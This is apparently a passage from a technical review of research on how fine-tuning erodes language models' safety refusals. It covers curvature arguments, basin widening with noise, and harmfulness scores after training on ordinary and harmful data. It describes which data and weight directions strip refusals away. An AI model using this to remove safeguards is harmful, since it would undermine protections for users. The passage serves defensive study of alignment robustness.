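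Real training leaves the guaranteed region at once. The guaranteed score falls to 0.02 at a distance of 0.01 from the original weights, but a full-sized AdamW step on 7 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves them about 0.84, over 80 times as far. A basin five times as wide would extend the 0.01 to only 0.05, still much less than one step.

The guarantee also applies only to the noisy model, and someone who fine-tunes the weights has no reason to add noise before using them. Even if they do, the formula describes an average over many draws. To cover a single draw, Chen, Dong and colleagues subtract a term that contains the original network's Lipschitz constant, which the noise was supposed to make unnecessary.

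Fine-tuning directions fell between the random and worst cases. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the direction towards an official later version of the model behaved much like a random one. The direction from one pass over Alpaca, the ordinary instructions that weakened refusals in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, had a narrower basin. Ten steps on harmful data gave a direction along which all abilities collapsed quickly, until the model produced only openings such as "Sure, here is". All these lines were rescaled to the length of the random perturbations, so they probably extend far beyond the weights that ten training steps reach. They therefore show how damaging a direction is, not how damaged the fine-tuned model was.

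Chen, Dong and colleagues then tried to widen the basin in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the weights before computing each training gradient. The trained model could still hold a basic conversation under noise that made the original incoherent. But under that noise it did only about as well as a model trained on the same conversations with no earlier training on text, so the wider basin still did not preserve most of what the model had learnt earlier. They suggest using noise from the start of training, but lacked the resources to test this.

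### How curvature can turn harmless training towards refusals

Fine-tuning that starts in a harmless direction may not stay in it. Gradient descent computes a new gradient at every step, and the gradient changes direction as the weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this change explains why fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals.

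They assume that the aligned model already gives exactly the intended distribution of answers. The gradient of the alignment loss is then zero, and for a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ the loss rises by about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta$. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information matrix, is here the Hessian of the alignment loss. Let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the new task's loss at the aligned weights. The argument requires three conditions:

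- Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions have large curvature in $F$, and the rest have almost none.
- Initial orthogonality: $g$ has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- Curvature coupling: the vector $Hg$ does have such a component, of size at least $\gamma$ when weighted by the square root of $F$.

For very small steps, let $t$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. Expanding the path of the weights gives

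$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3).$$

The term in $t$ has no component along the sensitive directions, so movement along them comes from the $t^2$ term and grows like $\tfrac12\gamma t^2$. The alignment loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows like $\tfrac18\gamma^2t^4$.

An example with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how fine-tuning can damage alignment even when its first step does not. Suppose the alignment loss is $50v^2$, which depends only on $v$, and the new task's loss is $-u+uv$. At $u=v=0$ the task's gradient is $(-1,0)$, so the first step changes only $u$. Once $u$ is positive, the gradient also has a $v$ component, and training for time $t$ lowers $v$ to about $-t^2/2$. The alignment loss therefore grows about 16-fold each time $t$ doubles, from 0.00125 at $t=0.1$ to 0.02 at $t=0.2$ and about 0.33 at $t=0.4$.

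Checking the first training step would not reveal the problem here, and a gradient-norm penalty on the alignment loss would not either, because that gradient is already zero. Springer and colleagues conclude that a defence that identifies the sensitive directions once and blocks movement along them protects the model only temporarily. The defence would have to keep updating those directions as training proceeds. Booster has a similar weakness because its penalty accounts for only the next harmful step.

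Springer and colleagues overstate their result when they call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions. If the alignment loss in the example is changed to $50(v+u^2/2)^2$, its gradient and curvature at the starting point stay the same, so all three conditions still hold. But the valley of low alignment loss now bends, and training follows almost the same curve. The loss therefore grows like $t^8$ instead of $t^4$, and at $t=0.2$ it is about 0.000002 instead of 0.02. The published proof doesn't rule this out, because its formula for the damage has an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. An appendix considers sensitive directions that rotate, but it requires the coupling to exceed a constant that depends on the rotation, and the paper's experiments measure neither quantity.

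Damage that grows like $t^4$ also builds more slowly at first than the $t^2$ damage from a task whose gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start. Deliberately harmful data is more likely to have such a gradient. The curvature argument applies mainly to accidental damage from ordinary data.

To test their account, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by changing all the weights. Another model then rated the tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

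| fine-tuning data | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken refusals | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
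| risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary data made Qwen considerably more harmful. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama with LoRA scored 1.10 after training on summaries or mathematics, compared with 1.11 before. Whether ordinary data does harm evidently depends on the model and the training method.

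They also calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model by putting its actual weight change into a compressed version of $\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta$. When training changed all the weights, the score mostly separated the harmful datasets from the ordinary ones. It missed the Alpaca examples chosen to weaken refusals, although training on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

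The evidence for low-rank sensitivity is weaker than it looks. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers, in a space compressed to 4,096 dimensions. If each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any model, so only the decline among those 100 is evidence of low rank.

None of these tests measures the curvature coupling, which would take too much computation at this scale, or checks whether the damage grows like $t^4$ during training. The overlap score tests the formula for damage once the weights have moved, but not the explanation of why they moved there. Curvature is a plausible cause of accidental damage, and the two-weight example proves that it can cause such damage, but we don't know how much of the damage in real models it explains.

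Measuring outputs at the released weights also can't show whether behaviour will stay stable when the weights change. Bakman and colleagues (2026) report that models with indistinguishable outputs can differ greatly after a single update, so a developer has to test stability on the weights themselves or after further training.
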